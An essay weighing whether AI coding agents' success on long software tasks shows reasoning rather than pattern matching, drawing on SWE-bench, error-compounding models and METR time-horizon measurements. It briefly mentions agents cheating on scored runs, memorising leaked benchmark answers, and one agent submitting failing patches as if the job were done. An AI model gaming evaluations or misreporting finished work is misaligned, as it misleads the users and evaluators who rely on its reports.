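# Does success at long software tasks show that AI agents reason?

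## The pattern-matching thesis and the agents said to test it

Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The pattern-matching thesis is the claim that such a model produces its answers by matching and recombining patterns from that text, not by reasoning. Much of the early debate focused on small puzzles and planning problems. The newer evidence comes from software engineering, where companies give language models access to computers and let them fix bugs in real programs on their own.

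A repository issue is a bug report or feature request filed against a real software project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 2,294 such issues, and the best model resolved 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the top score on a human-checked subset of these issues was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score partly because some of the answers were in the models' training data. The improvement seems to count against the pattern-matching thesis, although the leaked answers seem to support it. Interpreting this evidence requires being clear about what the systems do and which thesis is at stake.

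### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It becomes an agent when other software repeatedly turns parts of its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as a model that interacts with an environment by repeatedly acting and receiving feedback.

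The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the scaffold writes the prompts, picks the commands out of the model's replies and puts each result into the next prompt. Some scaffolds do little else. One that Anthropic built in 2024 had a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files, and it let the model decide the order of steps. SWE-agent is a scaffold that does more. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, its editor rejects changes that introduce syntax errors, and it shortens all but the last five results to one line each to keep old material from filling the model's input.

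Scaffolds also contain advice for the model. The prompt for Epoch AI's public *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation describes the issue, the repository and the available tools, and tells the model not to change the tests. SWE-agent's prompt recommends reproducing the bug before trying to fix it, and by default it includes a worked example of a solved issue. Some of the methodical habits seen in an agent's logs therefore follow instructions that a person wrote.

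A verifier is anything that checks a proposed answer, such as a test suite, a compiler, a proof checker or a second model. An agent fixing a bug usually encounters several. The syntax check in SWE-agent's editor is one, and the program being fixed is another when the agent runs it to see whether the bug is gone.

### One issue, from report to patch

Pylint checks Python code for likely mistakes. It also reports reminders that programmers leave in comments, and users can choose which tags mark a reminder. One user found that pylint ignored tags made up entirely of punctuation. With the tags set to "YES" and "???", it reported the comment beginning "YES:" but not the one beginning "???:".

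Yang and colleagues gave this report to SWE-agent running GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The agent first reproduced the fault by creating a small file with the two comments and running pylint on it. It then searched the repository for the code that handles the option and, after some trouble with the search command, found the right file. The file contained a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that required a "word boundary" after each tag. A word boundary is a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is one between the "S" of "YES" and a colon, but not between a question mark and a colon, so the expression could never match "???". The agent changed the expression to require only that the tag be followed by a character other than a letter, digit or underscore, or by the end of the line. It ran pylint on its file again, saw both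 comments reported, deleted the file and submitted the change.

The patch passed the project's tests but differed slightly from the one the maintainers had written, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may have side effects those tests miss.

In a second log, the agent was less methodical. It was repairing Requests, a library for sending web requests, which garbled the name of the request method when a program supplied it as raw bytes. The agent found the faulty line, added a check that decodes the bytes, and only then wrote a script to test the fix. The script succeeded, but the agent had never run it on the unrepaired code, so the result was weaker evidence than the agent assumed in its closing remarks. This patch also passed. The agent had written its own decoding code, whereas the maintainers had fixed the fault by calling a function already in the library that does the same job.

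Both logs are consistent with more than one explanation. In the pylint case, the bug report describes only the symptom, a problem with question marks. The fix required connecting that symptom to a rule about word boundaries, which looks like diagnosis. But programmers often make mistakes with word boundaries, and the public code and discussion used to train models probably include many accounts of them. The agents' patches differ from the maintainers' patches, which is some evidence against word-for-word copying but almost none against adapting a remembered fix.

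### How SWE-bench turns issues into a score

Both issues belong to SWE-bench, the benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues built from 12 popular Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The tasks are spread very unevenly across the projects, with 850 coming from Django, a framework for building websites.

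For each task, the system under test receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must return a patch. The human patch, known as the gold patch, changes 32.8 lines on average. Evaluators apply the system's patch and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the fault. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. A patch counts only if every test in both groups passes. The system sees neither group of tests. No one grades style, so the patch with the duplicated function in Requests received full marks.

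Some of these tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user asks why the library ignores a certain setting. The hidden test requires a warning with one exact wording, which the developers had settled in a discussion the agent cannot read. To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and dropped any task in which even one of the three saw a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The cleaner set is also easier for agents. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the subset, both with the best scaffold OpenAI tried.

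The developers also estimated how long each repair would take a person. Of the 500 repairs, they put 196 at under fifteen minutes and only 45 at more than an hour. A high score on SWE-bench Verified therefore mostly reflects success on short tasks. Claims about long tasks rest on a separate measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

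### Four versions of the thesis

People who say that a language model "only matches patterns" may be making any of several claims, and a result that refutes one may not count against another.

The narrowest version of the pattern-matching thesis is instance recall, in which the model succeeds because it saw the same problem, or its solution, in training. There is reason to suspect this with SWE-bench, since its issues and their fixes have been public for years. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the human patch, or exact details of the issue text, for at least some tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether models have learned the benchmark or memorised it. They disguise the repositories by changing names, layout and local code while keeping the program's behaviour the same.

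This version of the thesis is testable. If a model can only recall instances, it must fail on issues filed after its training data ended and on private code it never saw. Evidence of recall supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because a model may have memorized an answer it could also work out, much as a mathematician may remember a proof he could have found.

The template-matching version of the thesis attributes more ability to the model. On this view, the model adapts stored solution schemas to new cases and fails on problems that are far from all of them. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a record exactly as stored, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it blends what it has absorbed and often produces text that nobody wrote.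 This version of the thesis predicts novel output, so such output is not evidence against it.

Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, supports the description with an experiment. In Blocks World, a standard exercise, the solver must restack blocks into a required arrangement using a few permitted moves. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When Kambhampati's group renamed the objects and moves but kept the structure of the problems the same, GPT-4's performance collapsed. Conventional planning programs had no trouble, as one would expect of anything that works from the rules, which do not depend on the names. The finding is about a model from 2023, but the test can be run on any model.

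Kambhampati also separates two things that a planner needs. The first is knowledge of the possible actions, what each requires and what each brings about. The second is the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that works when carried out, even where one step interferes with another. Kambhampati complains that many papers credit models with planning on evidence of the knowledge alone. A model might produce a plausible outline for a wedding, for example, without producing a plan that anyone could execute. This objection applies less to software repair, because patches are executed and the pass-to-pass tests check whether a repair in one place does damage in another. François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, made a related distinction in 2019 between skill at a task, which enough training can produce, and intelligence, which Chollet tied to how efficiently a system acquires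 new skills.

If agents only match templates, they cannot solve problems far from any stored schema. Kambhampati grants that it is hard to tell memory from problem-solving, in people as well as machines. He gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidate to hear it but now mostly reveals who has studied the question banks. But unless sceptics say in advance how far from a stored schema a problem must be, they can always conclude from a success that a template was closer than it had seemed. Kambhampati comes close to this when he argues that any improvement from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, only turns planning into retrieval. Applied without limit, this argument would count every success by a trained model as retrieval.

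According to the system-level reply, the agents do succeed, but any reasoning is done by the model together with its tools, search and checkers. This reply also draws on Kambhampati, who describes a model that supplies guesses and an outside verifier that establishes which are correct. If a person keeps prompting until the answer is right, the credit goes to the person, as it did with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. Kambhampati notes that, for code in particular, an interpreter in the loop can point out syntax errors.

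The surrounding software has a large effect on an agent's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. According to SWE-bench, some entries on the public leaderboard also make several attempts at a task or add a stage of review. But the hidden tests cannot have guided the agent, because it never sees their results. Anthropic observed that its agent often submitted a failing patch as if the job were done. In the pylint case, the agent was guided by pylint's output on a file that the model had written for the purpose, so the model itself determined what pylint checked.

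This reply places no limit on what the whole system can do. But if the system succeeds mostly because of the checkers, a model should do much worse without them, and putting a better model into the same scaffold should help little.

The conceptual version concerns understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning text without access to what the text is about, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Bender and other co-authors later gave the view its popular name when they described language models as "stochastic parrots". If the claim holds a priori, before anyone looks at the evidence, it rules out no behaviour, and even an agent that did a year of engineering would not count against it.

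The argument is about models trained on form alone, so it may not apply to a model whose developers also train it on the results of running programs. Those results arguably give the model something more to learn from, although they too reach it as text. The argument is also about understanding, which is a different question from reasoning. The planning programs that handled Kambhampati's renamed blocks reason correctly from rules, but hardly anyone supposes that they understand what a block is.

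### Block's lookup table

Except for the conceptual version, these claims are about the process inside the system, while a benchmark records only the output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to show how little output can reveal about process. The machine takes Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

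Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of different strings of sentences a person can type in that time is enormous but finite. A team of programmers with unlimited patience could pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that string. When the judge answers, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge says, but in Block's phrase it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

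Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. A chess example makes the same point without the vast library. A man plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but they don't show how well he can play chess himself.

Block holds that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it. This answers the objection that, by his reasoning, any computer's intelligence would belong to its programmers. The lookup table merely echoes its programmers' intelligence because its processing lacks "richness", though Block admits he can't say much about what that richness is. The argument therefore shows that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine merely echoes its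 programmers.

Nobody could build the table, either. If the judge speaks thirty times and chooses each time among only a thousand sentences, there are 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, replying to Block in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), argues that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test, so a hypothetical one is a poor reason to distrust such tests.

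Block's machine would be easy to build for a fixed, published benchmark, though it is impossible for open conversation. All 2,294 gold patches in SWE-bench total about 75,000 changed lines, which would fit on a phone. A program that looked up each task and printed its patch would get a perfect score, so it matters a great deal whether an agent's tasks were new to it.

### A working definition of reasoning

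Sceptics and their opponents could both use a definition of reasoning that excludes the lookup table without excluding machines just for being machines. On this definition, a system reasons about a problem when it combines facts and rules into a solution that fits that problem's own constraints, had no stored solution that would have worked, and would have changed its solution to match if the constraints had changed. Irrelevant changes, such as new names for the blocks, should make no difference.

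The last part makes the definition testable. Suppose the pylint report had been about tags that failed because of the character before them. A system that reasons should then have changed the beginning of the expression and left the end alone, while one that had merely stored the repair would still have changed the end.

Even if the two sides agreed on the definition, they would still disagree about whether the agents reason. Kambhampati requires a reasoner not only to answer correctly but to be able to establish from first principles that its hunch is right. A defender of the models can reply that working programmers seldom do this and run the tests instead. The two sides would also disagree about whether a model that writes a test and lets the computer run it has done the checking itself. They would disagree most about what counts as a stored solution that would already have worked. Programmers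 have been fixing bugs in public for decades, so almost any repair resembles some earlier one, and the two sides have no agreed measure of how close the resemblance must be.

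## What long tasks should show if the thesis is true

Studying long tasks seems to avoid this disagreement, because anyone can count the steps in an agent's log. A system that only matches patterns will presumably make occasional mistakes. If it also cannot detect them, they should accumulate, and it should almost never succeed at tasks beyond some length.

### How errors compound

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun described the problem on the slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

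The same formula applies to an agent's actions. Let p be the chance that one step goes right. If every step has to go right, and each is independent of the others, the agent completes n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At p = 0.99, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps it can complete half the time, is n = ln 0.5 / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Two agents with these values of p would score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though the second agent's 50% horizon is ten times as long.

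Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Under these assumptions, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, or after about 700 tokens at 0.1%. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens and succeeds half the time would need an error rate near one in 72,000. Either its errors are that rare or at least one of the assumptions is false. LeCun conceded in March 2024 that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

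The formula would equally describe a mathematician who made one mistake in every hundred lines and never reread the work, so it isn't specific to pattern matching. The third assumption connects it to the thesis, because a system that merely continues familiar text might be unable to notice that it had gone wrong.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) contains evidence of template matching and a proof that errors compound. The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an exercise in picking numbers from a list, and drew each solution as a graph of small operations that feed into one another. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on the sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones. The researchers could count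 how often partial computations appeared in the training data, and those behind GPT-3's correct answers appeared more often than those behind its wrong answers. They concluded that the models match fragments of computations they have seen.

Dziri and colleagues' proof covers tasks in which each step works on the result of the step before. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step, and c the chance that a step taken from a wrong result arrives at a right one anyway. Over many steps, the probability of being right approaches a limit no higher than c/(c + ε). They took c to be far smaller than ε, because a model that multiplies the wrong number will hardly ever get the right product by accident. With ε at 1% and c at one in 10,000, the formula gives about 1%. But if the system recovers from errors by some means other than luck, and c is 9%, it gives 90%, however long the task.

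### What recovery does to the horizon

Agents can repair their mistakes by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. Let r be the share of mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before they do lasting damage. The effective success rate per step is then p + (1 − p)r, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 0.999. The agent still makes a mistake every hundred steps on average, but its horizon is 693 steps, the same as that of an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

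The correction rate of nine in ten is an illustration, and measured rates vary widely with the kind of error. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents that turned design files into programs corrected 70% of their 590 errors, which in the formula would extend a horizon of 69 steps to 231. They corrected more than 85% of errors that produced a compiler-style message, but only 17% of those where the only sign was an ambiguous configuration signal. Most of the 590 errors were failed tool calls, such as a request for a missing file, which are easy to notice. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of how errors spread, where the software that executes a command catches bad syntax, but a well-formed command that does the wrong thing runs without raising an error.

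*SecondChance* (2026) reports much lower rates. It tests agents on runs that already contain an error, and it distinguishes correcting the error from recovering completely. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases on its own and 27% when given a repair plan. A repair rate of 16% would lengthen a 69-step horizon only to about 82 steps. Some errors also turn out not to matter, which complicates the formula. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

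Noticing an error and repairing it are separate abilities. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents that operate ordinary computer applications took over runs containing an earlier mistake. None recognised the mistake more than 44% of the time, and most runs in which an agent did recognise it still failed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, so it cannot give an overall repair rate. It does show that runs often failed for reasons other than missing information.

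In terminal work, evidence of an error may also come too late to save the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. Half had made the decisive error by step 7. The typical run could no longer be saved by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

Even so, agents have become better at repairing their mistakes. According to *RepoLaunch* (2026), 23.4% of GPT-4's failures in the original SWE-agent experiments involved repeatedly making an edit and getting an error. The share was under 4% for recent models, though on a different set of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes more and repeated failed actions less.

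A growing horizon therefore measures a fall in the rate of harmful errors that go unrepaired. It doesn't show whether the agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them, or how it repairs them. An agent could raise r by working out from an error message which of its beliefs was false, which is clearly reasoning. It could also raise r by applying a standard fix for that type of message, or by rewriting the line until the code compiles, and neither of these is clearly reasoning.

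### The half-life model

Horizon studies usually measure tasks in human time instead of steps, because agents divide the same task into different numbers of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the compounding argument to human time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If that horizon is h, the agent completes a task of length t with probability (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>, so doubling the length of the task squares the probability.

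The model predicts, without further data, that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because setting (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup> equal to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 chance of completing them all, or about half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across AI models, while the predicted ratio is about three.

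Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that repairs nine errors in ten also has a constant failure rate, only a lower one, so its success declines along a curve of the same shape. Ord's comparison with people is more suggestive. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which under a constant failure rate implies 6.25% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at fixing a failed subtask. Ord notes that the same pattern would also appear if the sample mixed strong and weak programmers, each with a constant failure rate.

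Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) replaces the constant rate with a more flexible curve, the Weibull. It puts the chance of success at exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes. At k = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task proceeds. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon should be six to seven times as long as the 80% horizon, so the ratios that Kwa and colleagues measured lie between the two models' predictions. A falling risk would support the view that agents reason, since it suggests that an agent understands a problem better as it works.

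The curve can't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would succeed on about 47% of one-hour tasks, and nearly all of those successes would be on easy tasks. On two-hour tasks it would still succeed about 44% of the time. If every task had the same constant risk, the figure would be 22%. The risk therefore appears to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved more generally that, in a standard model of how tasks differ, no horizon curve of the usual shapes can rule out a risk that rises during each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

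Zhao found a better test in repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one task as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. It should succeed on the longer tasks more often than that if the risk falls during a task, and less often if the risk rises. Applied to data from METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, the test gave no evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, it pointed to rising risk, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising risk could mean that mistakes compound within a task, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

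### Execution without planning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided these ambiguities with a task whose steps are all equally hard. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because they supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only had to carry out the steps.

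All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result, but the actual rate rose as the run went on.

To test whether the longer input was the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. With every earlier answer corrected, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record, the more often the models erred on the next sum. Making the model larger did not reduce this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They also estimated, from published notes on failed runs, that something similar was involved in 20% to 48% of failures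 on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

The pattern-matching thesis predicts self-conditioning, since the most natural continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. But self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This counts against the idea that a language model must imitate whatever precedes its answer, but it does not show that the models can recover from mistakes, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. The models may have ignored old mistakes, which is easier than finding and undoing them. Their working did not refer back to earlier answers, and ordinary models also improved when the researchers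 deleted most of the record.

Writing out their working also let models execute far more steps in a single reply. None of the larger models tested could reliably add more than six numbers without doing so. When they wrote out their working, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps at an 80% success threshold, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 corrected none of its errors, its figure implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

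Sinha and colleagues use these findings to answer critics who treat failure on long, simple puzzles as proof that a model cannot reason. A model may have the right method and still make a mistake the thousandth time it applies it. But the number of steps a model can execute is also poor evidence that it reasons, since a few lines of ordinary code could add 2,176 numbers without any reasoning. Evidence of reasoning would have to come from how the model chooses the steps, and in this experiment the researchers chose them.

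### Why branching defeats a table but not a template

In a real software task, what an agent should do next depends on what its last command printed, which depends on everything it did before. Suppose each command can produce ten results that call for different responses. After 50 commands there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible histories, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A lookup table like Block's, which stores a reply for every history, is as impossible here as in open conversation.

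This argument works only if the agent needs to read the results of its commands. An agent that remembers the finished patch can issue 50 commands, ignore their output and submit the patch at the end. Its log will be as long as that of an agent that worked the problem out, so a long log on an old, public issue is no evidence against instance recall.

Template matching can still work when a task branches into many possible histories, because one template can cover many of them. A rule such as "if the message names a missing module, check the import" applies whatever happened 40 commands earlier. A few thousand such rules, each triggered by the latest message, could produce a sensible next move in nearly all of the 10<sup>50</sup> histories. LeCun gave a similar description of models in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He said they can plan a trip from New York to Paris if their training included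 similar plans, but in a situation they have never seen they can only "regurgitate the template that they've been trained on".

Success at long tasks still counts against this version of the thesis, since a longer task gives an agent more chances to meet something unfamiliar. Suppose one step in a hundred lies outside every stored template, and a template matcher always fails on such steps. The chance that a task of n steps contains none of them is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is the earlier compounding formula with unfamiliar steps in place of slips. That chance is 82% for 20 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. A template matcher should therefore do well on short tasks and fail most long ones, even if it never makes a careless mistake.

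### One result scored under four versions

The value of a success as evidence depends on how probable it was under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a success that was equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an agent resolves an issue filed after its model's training data ended, with a sound repair that takes 20 steps. Suppose also that a system that reasons about such issues, but sometimes makes mistakes, would resolve 60% of them. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, not measured.

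| Version of the thesis | Chance of success if it is true | Likelihood ratio in favour of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instance recall | 3% | 20 |
| Template matching | 49% | 1.2 |
| System-level reply | 60% | 1 |
| Conceptual version | 60% | 1 |

The 3% for instance recall allows for the chance that someone had already published the same repair for another project. A person who began with even odds between recall and reasoning should now favor reasoning by 20 to 1. A failure would have shifted the odds toward recall by a factor of about 2.4, because the chance of failure was 40% under reasoning and 97% under recall.

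For template matching, the table combines the 60% with the 82% chance that a 20-step task contains nothing unfamiliar. The resulting ratio of 1.2 would hardly change anyone's mind. The system-level reply and the conceptual version both allow for the success, so their ratios would stay at 1 even if the agent resolved a thousand issues.

Longer tasks change only the template-matching row. Careless slips lower both probabilities by the same proportion, so they cancel and leave a ratio of 1/0.99<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of steps. The ratio is 2.7 at 100 steps and 20 at 300, so a single success on a fresh 300-step task would be as strong evidence against template matching as success on a short fresh issue is against recall.

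The ratio of 20 holds only if the sceptic commits in advance to a rate of one unfamiliar step in a hundred. If the sceptic decides after the 300-step success that the rate was one in a thousand, the ratio falls to 1.35. The lower rate could be correct, since developers train each new model on more code.

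## Measurements of how long a task agents can complete

Whether longer tasks contain more unfamiliar material depends on the tasks. Those used to calculate the 50% time horizon come from METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley that has been adding to its collection since 2025.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the usual number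 of attempts at about four per task. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

The professionals have never seen the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

METR's staff then choose a scaffold for the agent by running tests on a small, separate set of tasks. They run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores of those runs.

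Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the agent's chance of completing it, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and the log odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(α − 1.39)/β</sup> minutes.

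METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as a forum user reported at the time (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*). These two numbers determine the whole curve. The log odds of success fall by 1.39 over the 2.45 doublings from 25 to 137 minutes, so β is 0.565 and α is 4.01. For a one-hour task, the log odds are 4.01 − 0.565 × 5.91 = 0.67, which is a 66% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the chance is 26%. The curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR does not report horizons at that level. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

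GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works on them. When agents complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR announced the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR observed that agents seemed to have more trouble with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

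Early in 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Using this version, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old one. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 89 days in the new version and 109 in the old.

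The difference came mostly from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But if human time determined how hard a task is for an agent, adding more tasks would have made the estimates more precise without favouring newer models.

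The table shows METR's estimates from the release of version 1.1, followed by a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
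| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the model could not do. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the data. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

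In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR could therefore place the model at 16 hours or more, but could not reliably measure how much more.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days in version 1.1 for models since 2023 but longer than its 89 days for models since 2024, so it is not clear evidence of acceleration. The update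 also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, and the models are weaker on these (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

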